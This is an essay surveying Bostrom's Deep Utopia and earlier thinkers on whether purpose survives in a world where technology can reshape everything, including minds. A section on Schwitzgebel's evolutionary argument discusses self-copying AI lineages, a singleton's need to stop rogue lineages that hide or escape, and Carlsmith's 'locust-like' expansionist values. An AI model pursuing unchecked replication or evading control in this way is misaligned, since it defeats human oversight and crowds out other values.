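# Bostrom's plastic utopia: what purpose remains when world and self can be changed at will

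## From Keynes to Deep Utopia: how the question arose, 1930 to 2024

In March 2024 Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would live for in a "solved world", where technology had solved all their practical problems. Machines do the paid work there and make most private effort pointless, since nobody needs to exercise to keep fit or study to learn. In the most extreme version, a "plastic utopia", people can give their surroundings, bodies and minds almost any form they want, so a person who felt useless could switch the feeling off. Would such people have anything left to do, and would it be bad for them if they didn't?

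People have asked smaller versions of this for a long time. The early ones were mostly about food and work.

### Plenty, and the fifteen-hour week

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, which Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes as a country with sausages for walls and cheese falling from the sky. For someone who laboured all day and often went hungry, endless food and permission to rest were paradise. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom remarks that many people now have full fridges and free weekends but do not think they live in utopia. Some are miserable in a new way, from boredom or lack of purpose.

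The economist John Maynard Keynes (1930) gave *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* as a talk in 1928 and published it in October 1930, during a slump. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. That requires compound growth of only about 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year.

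He then distinguished absolute needs, such as food and shelter, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, whose satisfaction puts them above their neighbours. Keynes granted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought growth would soon meet the absolute ones, and that people would then turn their energies to something other than getting richer. This worried him because evolution had fitted human beings for the struggle for subsistence. Winning it would take away their "traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. His evidence was the rich of his own day, most of whom, he thought, had failed disastrously at living without necessity.

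The fifteen-hour week in Keynes's essay is closer to a ration of work than an estimate of how much labour the economy would still require. He thought habit would leave everybody needing some work to be contented, so he proposed sharing out whatever was left in three-hour shifts, which might "put off the problem for a great while". His lasting remedy was a change in what people value. He complained that the "purposive" man does not love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not really the kittens either but the kittens' kittens, and so on forever.

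Philosophers would put the complaint in terms of instrumental and final value. A thing has instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about, as money is, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Keynes's purposive man sees only instrumental value, so he would have nothing left to value if he no longer needed means to an end.

Productivity grew as Keynes had predicted, but most of the leisure he expected did not follow. He had been extending a real trend, since the American full-time working week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Yet Bostrom estimates in the Clearer Thinking interview that people now work perhaps a quarter less than they did when Keynes wrote. He says that "greed has triumphed over sloth", and much of the extra income has gone on positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. If two billionaires each want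 the world's longest yacht, no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The economist Kaushik Basu (2024), in *What Keynes' Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, also blames greed. He writes that Keynes despised the pursuit of wealth for its own sake and supposed that others would come to share his ethics.

So Keynes was right to single out relative needs, but he misjudged how much of life they would take up. That mistake doesn't fully remove his worry. People kept working because they wanted more and because they could get it by working. Bostrom points out that the desire can persist even when work is no longer a way to satisfy it. If machines do nearly everything better and more cheaply, there will be almost no demand for human labour, and a person may want a longer yacht as badly as ever but have no way to earn one. People would then have leisure whether or not they chose it.

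### Machines for living, and games

Keynes took away material need and left everything else in place. Two philosophers in the 1970s took away more.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached, feeling that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know that none of it was happening. You could choose your experiences in advance, two years' worth at a time. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that they care about something besides how life feels from the inside. He thought they want to do things, not just seem to do them, and want to be a certain sort of person, whereas he called someone floating in the tank "an indeterminate blob".

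Nozick then added two more machines, which readers discuss much less but which matter more here. A transformation machine would turn you into any sort of person you wanted to be. A result machine would produce in the world any result that you would have produced yourself. Nozick thought that something would still be missing, and suggested that people want to live their own lives in contact with reality, which no machine can do for them. Together, the two machines provide most of the scenario that Bostrom described fifty years later.

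The experience machine bears on a long dispute about what makes a life good for the person living it. On subjective accounts, this depends on the person's own experiences or wants. Hedonism, which counts pleasure as the only final good, is the simplest of these. On objective accounts, some things, such as knowledge, friendship or achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If Nozick is right, the thought experiment counts against hedonism, but other subjective accounts can survive it. Someone who wants to write a real novel does not get what they want in the tank, so plugging in can be bad for them even on a theory that equates the good life with getting what one wants. That defence weakens once people can edit their wants, because they could delete the wish for a real novel before entering the tank and then lack nothing they want.

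People may refuse to plug in just because they are attached to the life they have, so it is unclear how much their refusal proves. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking people to suppose that they were *already* in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing in particular about the life outside, close to half preferred to stay, though I assume nobody thinks this vindicates hedonism.

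 It does suggest that part of the reluctance Nozick relied on is reluctance to change.

Wireheading is a cruder relative of the experience machine. It produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain, without simulating experiences such as writing a novel or making a friend. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send current into their own brains. Bostrom tells Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure may be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds after trying it. But a strong enough drug can also alter the judgement of whoever takes it, so their change of mind would be weak evidence that pleasure matters that much.

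Bernard Suits approached the question through the activity of playing games. The hero of *The Grasshopper* (1978) is the insect from Aesop's fable who idles through the summer while the ants store food. He defends idleness to his disciples by defining playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could carry it there by hand, but accepts rules that forbid this efficient method because without them there would be no golf.

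Suits then imagines a society in which people can get any material good by wishing for it, nobody has psychological troubles, and all the science is finished. He thinks people there would play games, in a broad sense of the word. Suppose a man in this society builds houses because he enjoys it, although he could get one by wishing. He has chosen an inefficient means for the sake of the activity, so his carpentry is a game by Suits's definition. The same is true of a scientist who chooses to work on a problem instead of looking up the answer.

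Unlike the person in Nozick's tank, Suits's carpenter really does build a house, but nobody needs it. Suits thought a life of games was the ideal of existence, but he also gave his Grasshopper a disturbing vision in which the utopians decide that lives made up only of games are hardly worth living. They begin to persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better and that the old scientific problems need solving again. Bostrom calls goals that people set themselves in this way artificial purpose, and whether such goals can give a whole life purpose is still one of the main points in dispute.

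### What Bostrom had argued by 2008

Bostrom came to the subject through human enhancement. In April 2008 he published *Letter from Utopia*, a short piece of fiction in which a possible future self writes to a present-day human and begs to be brought into existence. The writer asks for three transformations: secure life against ageing and death, expand cognition, and elevate well-being. The writer also warns that fools will build fools' paradises, and offers no blueprint. But the letter describes little of daily life in utopia beyond bliss, beauty and unnamed games. In the 2020 revision the writer mentions having read all our libraries "in the blink of an eye", but does not consider how that affects the point of reading.

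In the academic paper *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: healthspan (the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive), cognition and emotion. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most present people to become posthuman. The second claim goes further than the first, because a person might not survive the change as the same person. He does not address feasibility, cost or social effects.

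Bostrom rests much of his case on the preferences of the people best placed to judge. Old people in good health generally want another year, and gifted musicians seem at least as keen to improve as people with no ear. He sees little reason to suppose that the benefits stop exactly where the human range ends, but admits that this is not proof. One theory defines the valuable as whatever a person would value if perfectly rational, informed and acquainted with it, and nobody alive meets those conditions.

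Near the end of his 2008 paper, Bostrom makes an assumption that matters for Deep Utopia. He postulates a posthuman society that offers its members opportunities "broadly analogous" to those of contemporary society. In his illustration, on your 170th birthday you are inventing art forms and playing a game more absorbing than anything from your first century, but you are also still needed, because you help people through misfortunes and work in a large organisation to reduce the suffering of wild animals. To the objection that posthumans would find every challenge trivial, he replies that they could take on harder ones. That is a fair reply as long as some hard problems are left and no machine solves them first, but in 2008 he did not ask what happens otherwise.

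### The book of 2024

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) starts from there. On the book's web page, Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. This supposition lets him set aside alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and governance, which he had addressed in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also spends little time on the most obvious attraction of a solved world, the end of disease and misery, though he tells Clearer Thinking that this alone might be reason enough to want it.

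*Deep Utopia* also says little about the ethics of digital minds. Arena Magazine's review, *A Solved World*, finds it odd that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare. Cuthbertson, by contrast, took the book to describe a utopia open to any conscious being, including AI. Both can be right, because Bostrom may hope for a future that is good for digital minds without working out in this book what people would owe them.

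*Deep Utopia* has a strange form for a work of philosophy. Matthew Hammerton's review (2024) describes a week of fictional lectures by an older version of Bostrom, with a chapter for each day. Students and a blackout interrupt the lectures, and a dean cuts one short. Handouts and assigned readings, many of them allegorical tales, appear between the lectures, along with conversations at the public baths among three friends who have gatecrashed the course. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* credits the arrangement with letting the real Bostrom keep some distance from his ideas and attack them from several sides. The arrangement also makes it hard to tell what he believes. Hammerton found the experiment worthwhile but not wholly successful, and warns that the book does not systematically defend a central thesis.

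Bostrom gives two reasons for asking these questions now in the opening pages of *Deep Utopia*. Civilisation may be approaching a point at which people make consequential choices about what kind of future they want, and it would be better to have thought about it beforehand. The solved world can also serve as a "philosophical particle accelerator", in which extreme conditions expose the basic constituents of our values. This is Nozick's method on a larger scale. In ordinary life nearly everything worth doing is also useful for something, so it is hard to tell which activities people value for their own sake. Imagining a world where they are no longer useful lets us see which still seem worth having.

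Bostrom partly concedes a weakness in this method. He told Clearer Thinking that our goals depend on our present situation, so a very different life can seem like someone else's. If so, a reader who recoils from the solved world may have learned something about value, or may only be reacting to how unfamiliar that world is.

Hammerton thinks both reasons are excellent but complains that Bostrom "never circles back to them". He wanted reminders along the way, details of how particular discussions serve those aims, and a proper conclusion. Without these, he expects many readers to doubt that the problem deserves so many pages. Bostrom's remarks elsewhere partly address this complaint. He says in the Clearer Thinking interview that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia" and tries to think through what a solved world would imply, and he tells Cuthbertson that people will at some point have to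 deliberate about where to steer. If the book is meant to prepare readers for that decision, Bostrom can reasonably leave the decision to them, but Hammerton is right that he should make clear which of the book's puzzles bear on it.

Others doubt that anyone should aim at an end state. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2026), in *Protopia*, calls utopia impossible and undesirable, because progress needs new problems and a world without them would soon be boring. He prefers a future of small improvements. Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, partly disagrees, arguing that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people also need visions of utopia.

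Kelly may not avoid the difficulty by proposing small improvements. Bostrom's interviewer at Clearer Thinking had heard of a tribe that imagined the afterlife as ordinary life, except that the cows gave more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife would dream of sweeter fruit, then softer beds, and that repeating this step often enough leads to a solved world. Kelly has to answer that each improvement brings new problems, so the series never ends. That may be true of every improvement so far, but it is much less clear that it would hold for a civilisation near the limits of possible technology. His charge of boredom also assumes that the people there could not change what bores them.

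## Five kinds of utopia, and whether a plastic world is possible

Bostrom sorts utopias by how little they leave for people to do, and Daniel S. Smith's *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* lists his five kinds in order. The mildest is a utopia of government and culture, based on feminist, Marxist or other principles. Scarcity and illness remain, but in Scott Alexander's description in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the government shares resources fairly and everyone gets good free health care. A post-scarcity utopia adds material plenty for everyone, though people still have to work to produce it. In a post-work utopia, production needs no human labour. In a post-instrumental utopia, no practical purpose needs human effort, not even private ones such as staying healthy. A plastic utopia adds the power to reshape surroundings, bodies and minds.

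Suppose a woman runs to keep fit. Under good government she has a safe park and a decent doctor, but she still loses her fitness if she stops running. In a post-scarcity utopia she can also have any shoes and food she likes, but she has to fit her runs around a job. In a post-work utopia she has no job and can run all day, so each of these three changes has only benefited her.

In the post-instrumental utopia she no longer needs to run. In April 2024, on The Jeff Bullas Show's *Philosophy and AI*, Bostrom imagined a pill with the same physiological effects as an hour on the cross trainer, and Hammerton mentions nanobots that condition the body during sleep. She might keep running because she enjoys it. But in a plastic utopia she can get that enjoyment without running, from a drug or direct brain stimulation with no side effects. If she misses running, she can remove that feeling too.

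Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that "solved world" and "plastic world" are different concepts. If a society's machines did everything but its members refused to let anyone edit their brains, it would be solved without being fully plastic. A runner there would not need to run for her health, but would still have to run to get the feeling that running gives her.

### Losing the job

Bostrom complains that most discussion of automation stops at the post-work stage. At that stage, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), a robot would cost less than a worker's food, so people could not compete with robots and still earn enough to live on.

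Bostrom allows exceptions where customers care who did the work. Some people will pay more for a handmade trinket or prefer to watch human athletes. He adds priests, prostitutes and politicians in Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025). According to Bayesian Investor, Bostrom also thinks automating most but not all labour could push wages either up or down, so mass unemployment might come long after machines have taken over most of today's tasks.

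People without wages would have to live on income from capital and land. Bostrom thinks this income could pay for luxury for everyone if things go well. Smith objects that Bostrom mostly neglects class, and asks who the utopia is for. The question is fair, because the owners of productive machines might not share the proceeds. A post-work world is a utopia only if it keeps the good government found in the mildest kind of utopia.

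Bostrom calls the loss of purpose that comes from having no job "shallow redundancy". His remedy is a leisure culture, which would educate people for free time instead of employment. Hammerton quotes his list of the "playgrounds for our souls" this culture would encourage, which includes hobbies, spirituality, the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

Bostrom also has precedents for life without jobs. Nobody calls a seven-year-old or a pensioner unemployed, and according to Bayesian Investor, he suggests thinking of a jobless society in the same way. Someone in 1800 might have struggled to imagine how much leisure children and retired people now have. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds aristocrats and bohemians, who enjoy the arts; monastics, who live within themselves; and athletes.

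These examples are decent evidence that people can do without jobs, but weaker evidence that they can do without being useful. Children are preparing for adult life, and retired people look after grandchildren. Monks believe their prayers matter. And Keynes thought most of the idle rich had made a mess of idleness. Bostrom sets a low bar here. Smith quotes him saying that even a life of brawling, overeating and sleeping late could be a lot better than deprivation or endless work for a nasty boss. He's probably right, but plenty of people like their jobs, and for them such a life would compare less well.

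### Losing the reason to do anything

Hammerton reports that Bostrom finds shallow redundancy "relatively superficial". Most of the book is about deep redundancy, the loss of purpose that comes from having no practical reason to do anything oneself. A leisure culture doesn't solve this, because many leisure activities have practical aims. For each one, Bostrom looks for a shortcut that would give the same result at technological maturity, the state in which a civilisation's control over nature is close to the greatest physically possible. He thinks a large majority of activities would have one. People could still do things the long way, but the effort might seem pointless if pressing a button would achieve the same result.

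Shopping is the easiest case. EconTalk's *Purpose, Pleasure, and Meaning in a World Without Work* raises the question of whether anyone would still shop if an algorithm got better results. Someone who likes browsing for lamps could still do so, but would choose a worse lamp than the algorithm would.

Learning is much harder to replace. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom says that to install a skill directly, a machine would have to read the state of a brain's synapses, of which there may be trillions, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the person's character too much, and make those changes physically. Bostrom suggests that nanobots in the cortex might do this last part, and that it would be easier for people who had uploaded their minds to computers. He thinks this is a task for mature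 superintelligence, and recommends reading, thinking, talking and meditating until then. But if it can be done, someone who wants to *know* mathematics will no longer need to study, just as the runner will no longer need to run.

Bostrom doesn't exempt parenting from the loss of purpose, though it seems the obvious exception. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes his example of a machine nanny that is emotionally responsive, enriching and flawed in all the right ways. If a child would be better off with the nanny, then what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does the child some harm.

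That conclusion depends on a comparative idea of harm, on which I harm you if I leave you worse off than you would otherwise have been. Applied strictly today, it implies that a couple who raise their daughter lovingly, but slightly less well than the couple next door would have, are harming her by keeping her. Few people would accept this. It is easier to accept that the parents have a reason to get help, and that the reason grows stronger the more the helper outperforms them. If the machine were enormously better, insisting on doing everything themselves might start to look selfish.

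Bostrom qualifies the case in the interview with Bi. A parent and child have a relationship that is worth continuing, and replacing the parent with a robot would lose that value even if the robot did everything better and nobody could tell the difference. This gives an existing parent a good reason to stay. The reason is weaker for people deciding how to raise a child who isn't born yet, since they have no relationship to continue. They would have to argue that beginning a relationship with its parents is good enough for the child to outweigh whatever the machine does better. They could also share the work, leaving chores such as changing nappies to the machine and reading the bedtime stories themselves.

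### Feeling fine, and having reason to

Even without practical reasons to act, people could still do things because they enjoyed them. Autopotency, the power to change oneself at will, threatens that reason too. On The Jeff Bullas Show, Bostrom gives the example of a climber whose feet hurt all the way up but who gets a "jolt of joy" from the view at the top. If the climber wants only the joy, climbing is an inefficient way to get it, because autopotency could produce it directly.

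Bostrom mentions one way out. Someone who values not modifying themselves can't take the shortcut, so they still have to get their pleasure from the activity. But a plastic utopia also lets people edit that value, so they need some reason to keep it beyond happening to have it.

Autopotency also changes the worry about utopia, which is usually that people would be bored and feel empty. In a plastic utopia they could remove the boredom and install a sense of meaning, just as they could give themselves the bliss of wireheading. As Alexander puts it, the danger is that people would feel happy and full of meaning but their feelings would be "objectively wrong". The Economist gives an extreme case from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, where an immortal called Peer keeps engineering himself new passions. After spells of higher mathematics and opera, he prefers to think about table legs. Peer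 isn't bored, so he couldn't tell from his feelings if something had gone wrong with his life.

Some feelings can be mistaken more easily than others. Pride in having climbed a mountain is mistaken if the person took a pill at the bottom instead of climbing, and to make the pride complete, the pill would also have to supply a false memory of the climb. It's hard to see what would make a cheerful mood false. Editing a person's mind can therefore make them cheerful without deceiving them, but satisfaction at having done something still requires them to have done it. Fascination with table legs is somewhere in between, because it involves no false belief but may be more than table legs deserve.

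Someone also has to decide which edits to make, and one of the book's stories bears on this. In Alexander's retelling, the world's richest man dies and leaves his fortune to a foundation to benefit his cheap space heater, which he says improved his life when the people around him were backbiting and ungracious. The trustees have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on something with no preferences. They add an AI to it, and the heater gradually becomes superintelligent and perhaps divine. At the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if the heater had asked early on to have the AI disconnected so that it could remain a space heater.

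Nobody in the story is well placed to decide. The plain heater has no wishes. The augmented heater has some, but the trustees built its mind and might have got a different answer by building it differently. The superintelligent heater may well be glad they carried on, but any thorough enough alteration could produce something that approves of having been altered. Granting the request would also destroy the mind that made it.

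Unlike the heater, people have wishes before anyone alters them. This is a good reason to let adults refuse to be altered, but it doesn't settle what they should choose. It also doesn't help with children, whose parents would be in much the same position as the trustees.

Davis thinks Bostrom does not take this kind of change seriously enough. She calls it a fantasy that *Homo sapiens* would rule a solved universe while keeping its biology and its desires from the African savanna. In her view, anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change, and its inhabitants would mostly be "post-evolutionary life forms" and non-biological minds. She wonders what world Bostrom is writing about. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar complaint on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He would rather know what vastly more capable creatures would do than what someone like himself would do in their place.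 He also notes that the book's values are local, with little about honour, conquest or having as many descendants as the stars.

I think Davis's picture is the more plausible forecast. Bostrom imagines enhanced minds with greater powers of thought and appreciation, but he mostly asks whether their lives would contain things that present-day humans care about. That is defensible if the point is to help present-day humans choose a future, since they can only start from their own values. But a reader can't infer from the book how the inhabitants would see their own lives. They might find our worry about purpose as foreign as we find the heater's wish to remain a heater.

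### What technology cannot give everyone

Bostrom grants that no world could be perfectly plastic. ToSummarise.com's *New Book Summary* separates the physical limits he accepts from limits that come from the nature of our values. The Economist's main example of a physical limit is land. If people built powerful AI but never settled space, they might be extremely rich and spend much of their wealth on housing, as people in rich countries do now. Settling space would provide more room, but only a finite amount.

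Positional goods are limited by logic, so no technology could give both of Bostrom's yacht owners the longest yacht. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that such goods make up a growing share of what people want as they get richer. With autopotency, either owner could delete the wish to have the longest yacht, which Hirsch's consumers couldn't do. But one of them would have to drop out of the contest, and each would prefer it to be the other.

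Control over people is similar. If one resident wants to redesign a neighbour who would rather stay as she is, only one of them can get what they want. The world could be plastic for a despot but not for anyone else.

### Schwitzgebel's argument from evolution

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom mentions these limits but underrates them. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), he argues that competition would keep most technologically advanced futures from being plastic at all.

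He starts from the premise that evolution requires only that things reproduce at different rates and pass on traits that affect those rates. These conditions aren't specific to biology. An advanced AI system that can copy itself and bind its descendants to a stable design would start an evolutionary lineage. If its descendants multiply faster than they die, their number grows exponentially. Once there are several lineages, or one has branched, those that reproduce fastest make up a growing share of the population.

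Resources can't keep up with a population that keeps doubling. Schwitzgebel generously supposes that our descendants use 99.99 per cent of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99 per cent of the speed of light, and points out that this is still finite. By a rough calculation, the region's radius would grow a hundredfold between year 100 and year 10,000, and its volume a millionfold. Over the same period, a population that doubled only once a century, far less often than software could copy itself, would grow by a factor of 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29, if it found the resources.

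Those who don't care about reproducing would still have to compete with the lineages that do, especially if they stayed near the crowded origin. You might have the technology to turn a mountain into candy, but ten thousand other superintelligences would have different plans for it. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that they would fight, since evolution often rewards cooperation, and sexual selection might even favour artistic taste or benevolence. But Malthus argued that population growth tends to use up any gain in plenty, and Schwitzgebel doubts that he will be wrong forever, because the falling birth rates of today's rich countries might be temporary.

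Schwitzgebel adds that such a world would at least have something difficult and important to strive for, so its inhabitants would not be like bored, spoiled children. This may be true of the superintelligences, but it is much less clear for people like us. If machines still did everything better, ordinary humans would again be short of land and energy, and still unable to get more through their own effort.

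Bostrom is aware of the Malthusian problem. Smith reports that the book calls for controlling population across national borders, and quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom wrote that even rapid space colonisation could not keep up with freely multiplying uploads. Bayesian Investor complains that Bostrom raises the threat but says too little about the answer, which seems to be cooperation.

A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single point of decision at the highest level, would provide the necessary cooperation. It could be a world government, a dictator, an AI or even a moral code that was widely held and strongly self-enforcing. *What is a singleton?* (2006) argues that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Population growth is one such problem. Each power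 might prefer that all of them limit their growth, but any that does so alone will lose ground to the others. A singleton could set one limit on copying for everybody, with no outside rival to gain from ignoring it.

Schwitzgebel guesses that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single exponentially growing lineage would restart the competition. This argument is incomplete, because exponential growth starts small, and a singleton that controlled nearly all the resources could stop a rogue lineage while it was still tiny. To succeed, the lineage would have to hide until it was large, or escape. Escape is a real possibility in space, since a pursuer travelling at the same speed never makes up a head start, so the singleton would need enforcers at the frontier before the fugitives arrived. It would also need to keep those enforcers loyal over very long periods,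 during which they too could copy themselves and change.

Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025) makes the stakes of failure clearer. Carlsmith worries about "locust-like" value systems, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Anyone who spends resources on leisure, beauty or care for the weak has fewer left for expansion, so good values may be at an inherent disadvantage. This is much bleaker than Schwitzgebel's benevolent superintelligences with excellent taste. Timing also matters, because a singleton that formed after such value systems had spread would have to defeat them first. Bostrom told The Jeff Bullas Show that the transition to advanced AI might make a singleton more likely, but that it was "by no means a given".

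A nearly plastic world seems possible, provided that its people give up the freedom to multiply without limit and do so early. They would be taking a considerable risk. Bostrom points out that if a malevolent actor captured a singleton, nobody could flee to another power or hope for one to overthrow it. People under despots have often taken heart from seeing others live without one, and under a singleton they would have no such example.

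## Pleasure, activity and purpose without need

Bostrom compares practical needs, such as paying the rent and brushing one's teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. He told Clearer Thinking that necessities like these have shaped all human lives so far. Without them, people might become contented "pleasure blobs", or find something else to structure their lives.

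In *Deep Utopia* Bostrom offers what Cuthbertson reports as "five rings of defence" against futility: pleasure, richness of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement (ties to other people and traditions that call for a person's own action). Each later one is meant for readers who think the earlier ones are not enough. Alexander describes them as solutions for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating. Bostrom thinks pleasure may matter most, so the defences are not in order of importance. But he is surest of the early ones, and says of pleasure and rich experience that "we can put those in the bank".

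### Pleasure, and something to take pleasure in

Pleasure is a reason not to fear that people in utopia would be miserable. In the worst case, as Alexander sees it, people would find nothing else to do but would still live in perfect bliss. He quotes the book's line that "rivers would overflow" if the feeling turned into tears of gratitude.

Bostrom concedes that raw pleasure is "intellectually uninteresting and trite", which may be one reason philosophers pass over it quickly. Raw pleasure also makes people think of addicts, and when Bostrom describes the pleasure blob to Clearer Thinking, he pictures a junkie on a flea-infested mattress in a dark room. Most of what is wrong with the addict's life is separate from the pleasure. The addict is ill, neglects other people, has to find money for the next dose and enjoys each dose less than the last. A solved world could remove all of these problems.

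A comparison with pain also supports Bostrom's view, though he doesn't make it in the interview. Years of severe pain can ruin a life, even if the pain isn't about anything and serves no purpose. If a bare sensation can do that much harm, it is odd to say that an equally intense pleasant one does almost no good. Pleasure and pain may not be symmetrical, but critics who claim they aren't have to explain why.

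Hammerton reports Bostrom's suggestion that immense pleasure and experiences of "heartrending beauty" might make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton objects that this requires an account of how to weigh different goods against each other, which Bostrom doesn't supply. Without one, readers can accept or reject the suggestion depending on how much they already care about purpose, and the book gives them no reason to change their minds.

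Other critics accept the amount of pleasure but complain that it is mindless. In response, Bostrom adds what he calls "experience texture". People could take pleasure in contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, so that the experience has both an object and an emotional response to it. He points out that some traditional ideas of heaven have this form, with the blessed contemplating God and feeling love and happiness as a result. Enhanced minds could contemplate and enjoy much more. Alexander imagines giving people the refinement of the critic Harold Bloom, and then the capacity to appreciate works as far beyond us as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog.

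Alexander also imagines a walk in the woods at sunrise, on which you feel the joy you felt at the birth of your first child together with Einstein's excitement at his first glimpse of relativity. This is a weaker example, because you haven't just had a child or discovered anything for the feelings to be about. Bostrom wants the contemplation to be "well-targeted", so a better case would be someone who studies relativity until they understand it and is thrilled by what they understand. That person's thrill has a fitting object, which the walker's lacks, even if the two feel exactly the same.

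### Doing things, and having something to aim at

Someone who only contemplates is still a spectator, so Bostrom next adds autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. Alexander illustrates it with a stereotypical British aristocrat who reads the paper, drinks tea, walks his dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with Jane Austen by the fire, and whom nobody accuses of wireheading. The book's own example is your 162,330th cup of tea, which you drink on your 200th birthday and which may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier.

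With autopotency, the power to change oneself at will, people could have the enjoyment an activity brings without doing the activity. Autotelic activity, which is done for its own sake, therefore adds something beyond pleasure only if doing it is also valuable. That is plausible for at least some activities. Many people would rather talk to an old friend than just have the good feeling the conversation would give them.

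The aristocrat's day involves no difficulty, though, and he can't fail at anything. People who want effort and drama need a goal, and Bostrom proposes that they make one up. This artificial purpose, like the goal of one of Suits's games, includes limits on the means. Bostrom's example is a golfer who wants to get the ball into eighteen holes by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it into every hole wouldn't give her what she wants.

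A plastic utopia also offers subtler shortcuts. A robot could play the round for her, so the goal has to require that she play it herself. A device could steer her arms, so the goal also has to require that she control her own swing. She could even have an expert's skill installed overnight. That would help if she only wants to play well, but she has to rule it out if she wants to *become* good through practice. Because she is inventing the goal, she can add as many conditions as she likes, and no machine can meet them for her.

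People already live with shortcuts of this kind. A pilot landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005, and people still climb it on foot. Alexander says everyone knows that going up by helicopter is cheating. Hammerton adds that AI could design challenges that made full use of people's enhanced abilities, so people wouldn't have to invent them all themselves.

So artificial purpose provides effort and a real chance of failure, but no reason to care about the result apart from having decided to. If it starts to rain at the fifteenth hole, the golfer can go home and nobody is worse off, but if someone carrying water to a thirsty family turns back, the family stays thirsty. Bostrom accepts that some people will call artificial goals fake and want natural purposes, which they have reason to pursue and didn't invent just to have something to pursue.

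### What a friend can ask for

In his simplest example of a natural purpose, one person cares whether another's wishes come true, and the other wishes that the first would do something personally. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, suggests a wedding speech. Suppose Ben is getting married and wants his friend Anna to write the speech herself, and Anna wants Ben to get what he wants. An AI could write a better speech in a second, but then neither Ben nor Anna would get what they wanted.

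Anna could have the AI write the speech and lie about it. Ben would be pleased, but his wish was for Anna to write it herself. She could also edit herself so that she no longer cared about Ben's wishes, but that would remove her purpose without achieving it. To fulfill Ben's wish, she has to write the speech.

This differs from golf because the goal doesn't start with Anna. She finds that Ben wants something only she can provide. Cuthbertson gives two similar examples, a gift made by hand to express a feeling and a drawing a child makes for their parents, which nobody would want a machine to improve.

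Bostrom calls the bare two-person case "a bit hokey", and it gets more so when people arrange it on purpose. He says you could give a friend a purpose by adopting a preference, or by making yourself happier if the friend does a certain thing. In Arena Magazine, Davis reports that the book calls this the "gift of purpose". Alexander, who finds it gimmicky, imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and altering their own brain if necessary to guarantee the sadness. The climber then makes a real difference by preventing the sadness, and the pledger also does some good by giving the climber something to do.

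This amounts to creating a problem so that someone can solve it. Bostrom's version sounds kinder, because the friend gets extra happiness if the climb succeeds instead of misery if it fails. But in a plastic utopia the friend could have had that happiness anyway, and making it depend on the climb means the friend goes without it until somebody else reaches the top.

### If the friend can drop the wish

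Ben has autopotency, so he could delete his wish for a speech whenever he liked. It therefore isn't obvious that Anna's purpose is any more natural than the golfer's. Bostrom doesn't address this harder version of the problem in the interview.

It depends on why Ben has the wish. Suppose he adopted it only so that Anna would have something to do, and she writes the speech because he wants it. Then neither of them cares about the speech itself. If Anna said she would rather go swimming, Ben could drop the wish and they would lose nothing. They have in effect set up a two-player game, though the goal technically counts as natural on Bostrom's definition because Anna didn't invent it.

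Now suppose Ben wants the speech because he has known Anna for thirty years and would like to hear what she has to say. He could still delete the wish, but he has no reason to. Promises today work much like this. If you promise to help me move house, you have to turn up unless I release you. Nobody thinks my power to release you makes the promise a pretence. Anna's purpose can be natural in the same way, as long as Ben has a reason for his wish other than her need for a purpose.

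Autopotency makes the purpose more fragile. At present, if Anna hates public speaking, Ben can decide not to press her, but he can't easily stop wanting her to give the speech. In a plastic utopia he could, and she could ask him to. If the speech would make her wretched for a month, it would be selfish of him to insist on it when he could stop wanting it without losing anything. Purposes of this kind would therefore survive best when Anna is fairly willing to do the task. They can't replace needs that hold whether anyone likes it or not, such as a child's need for food.

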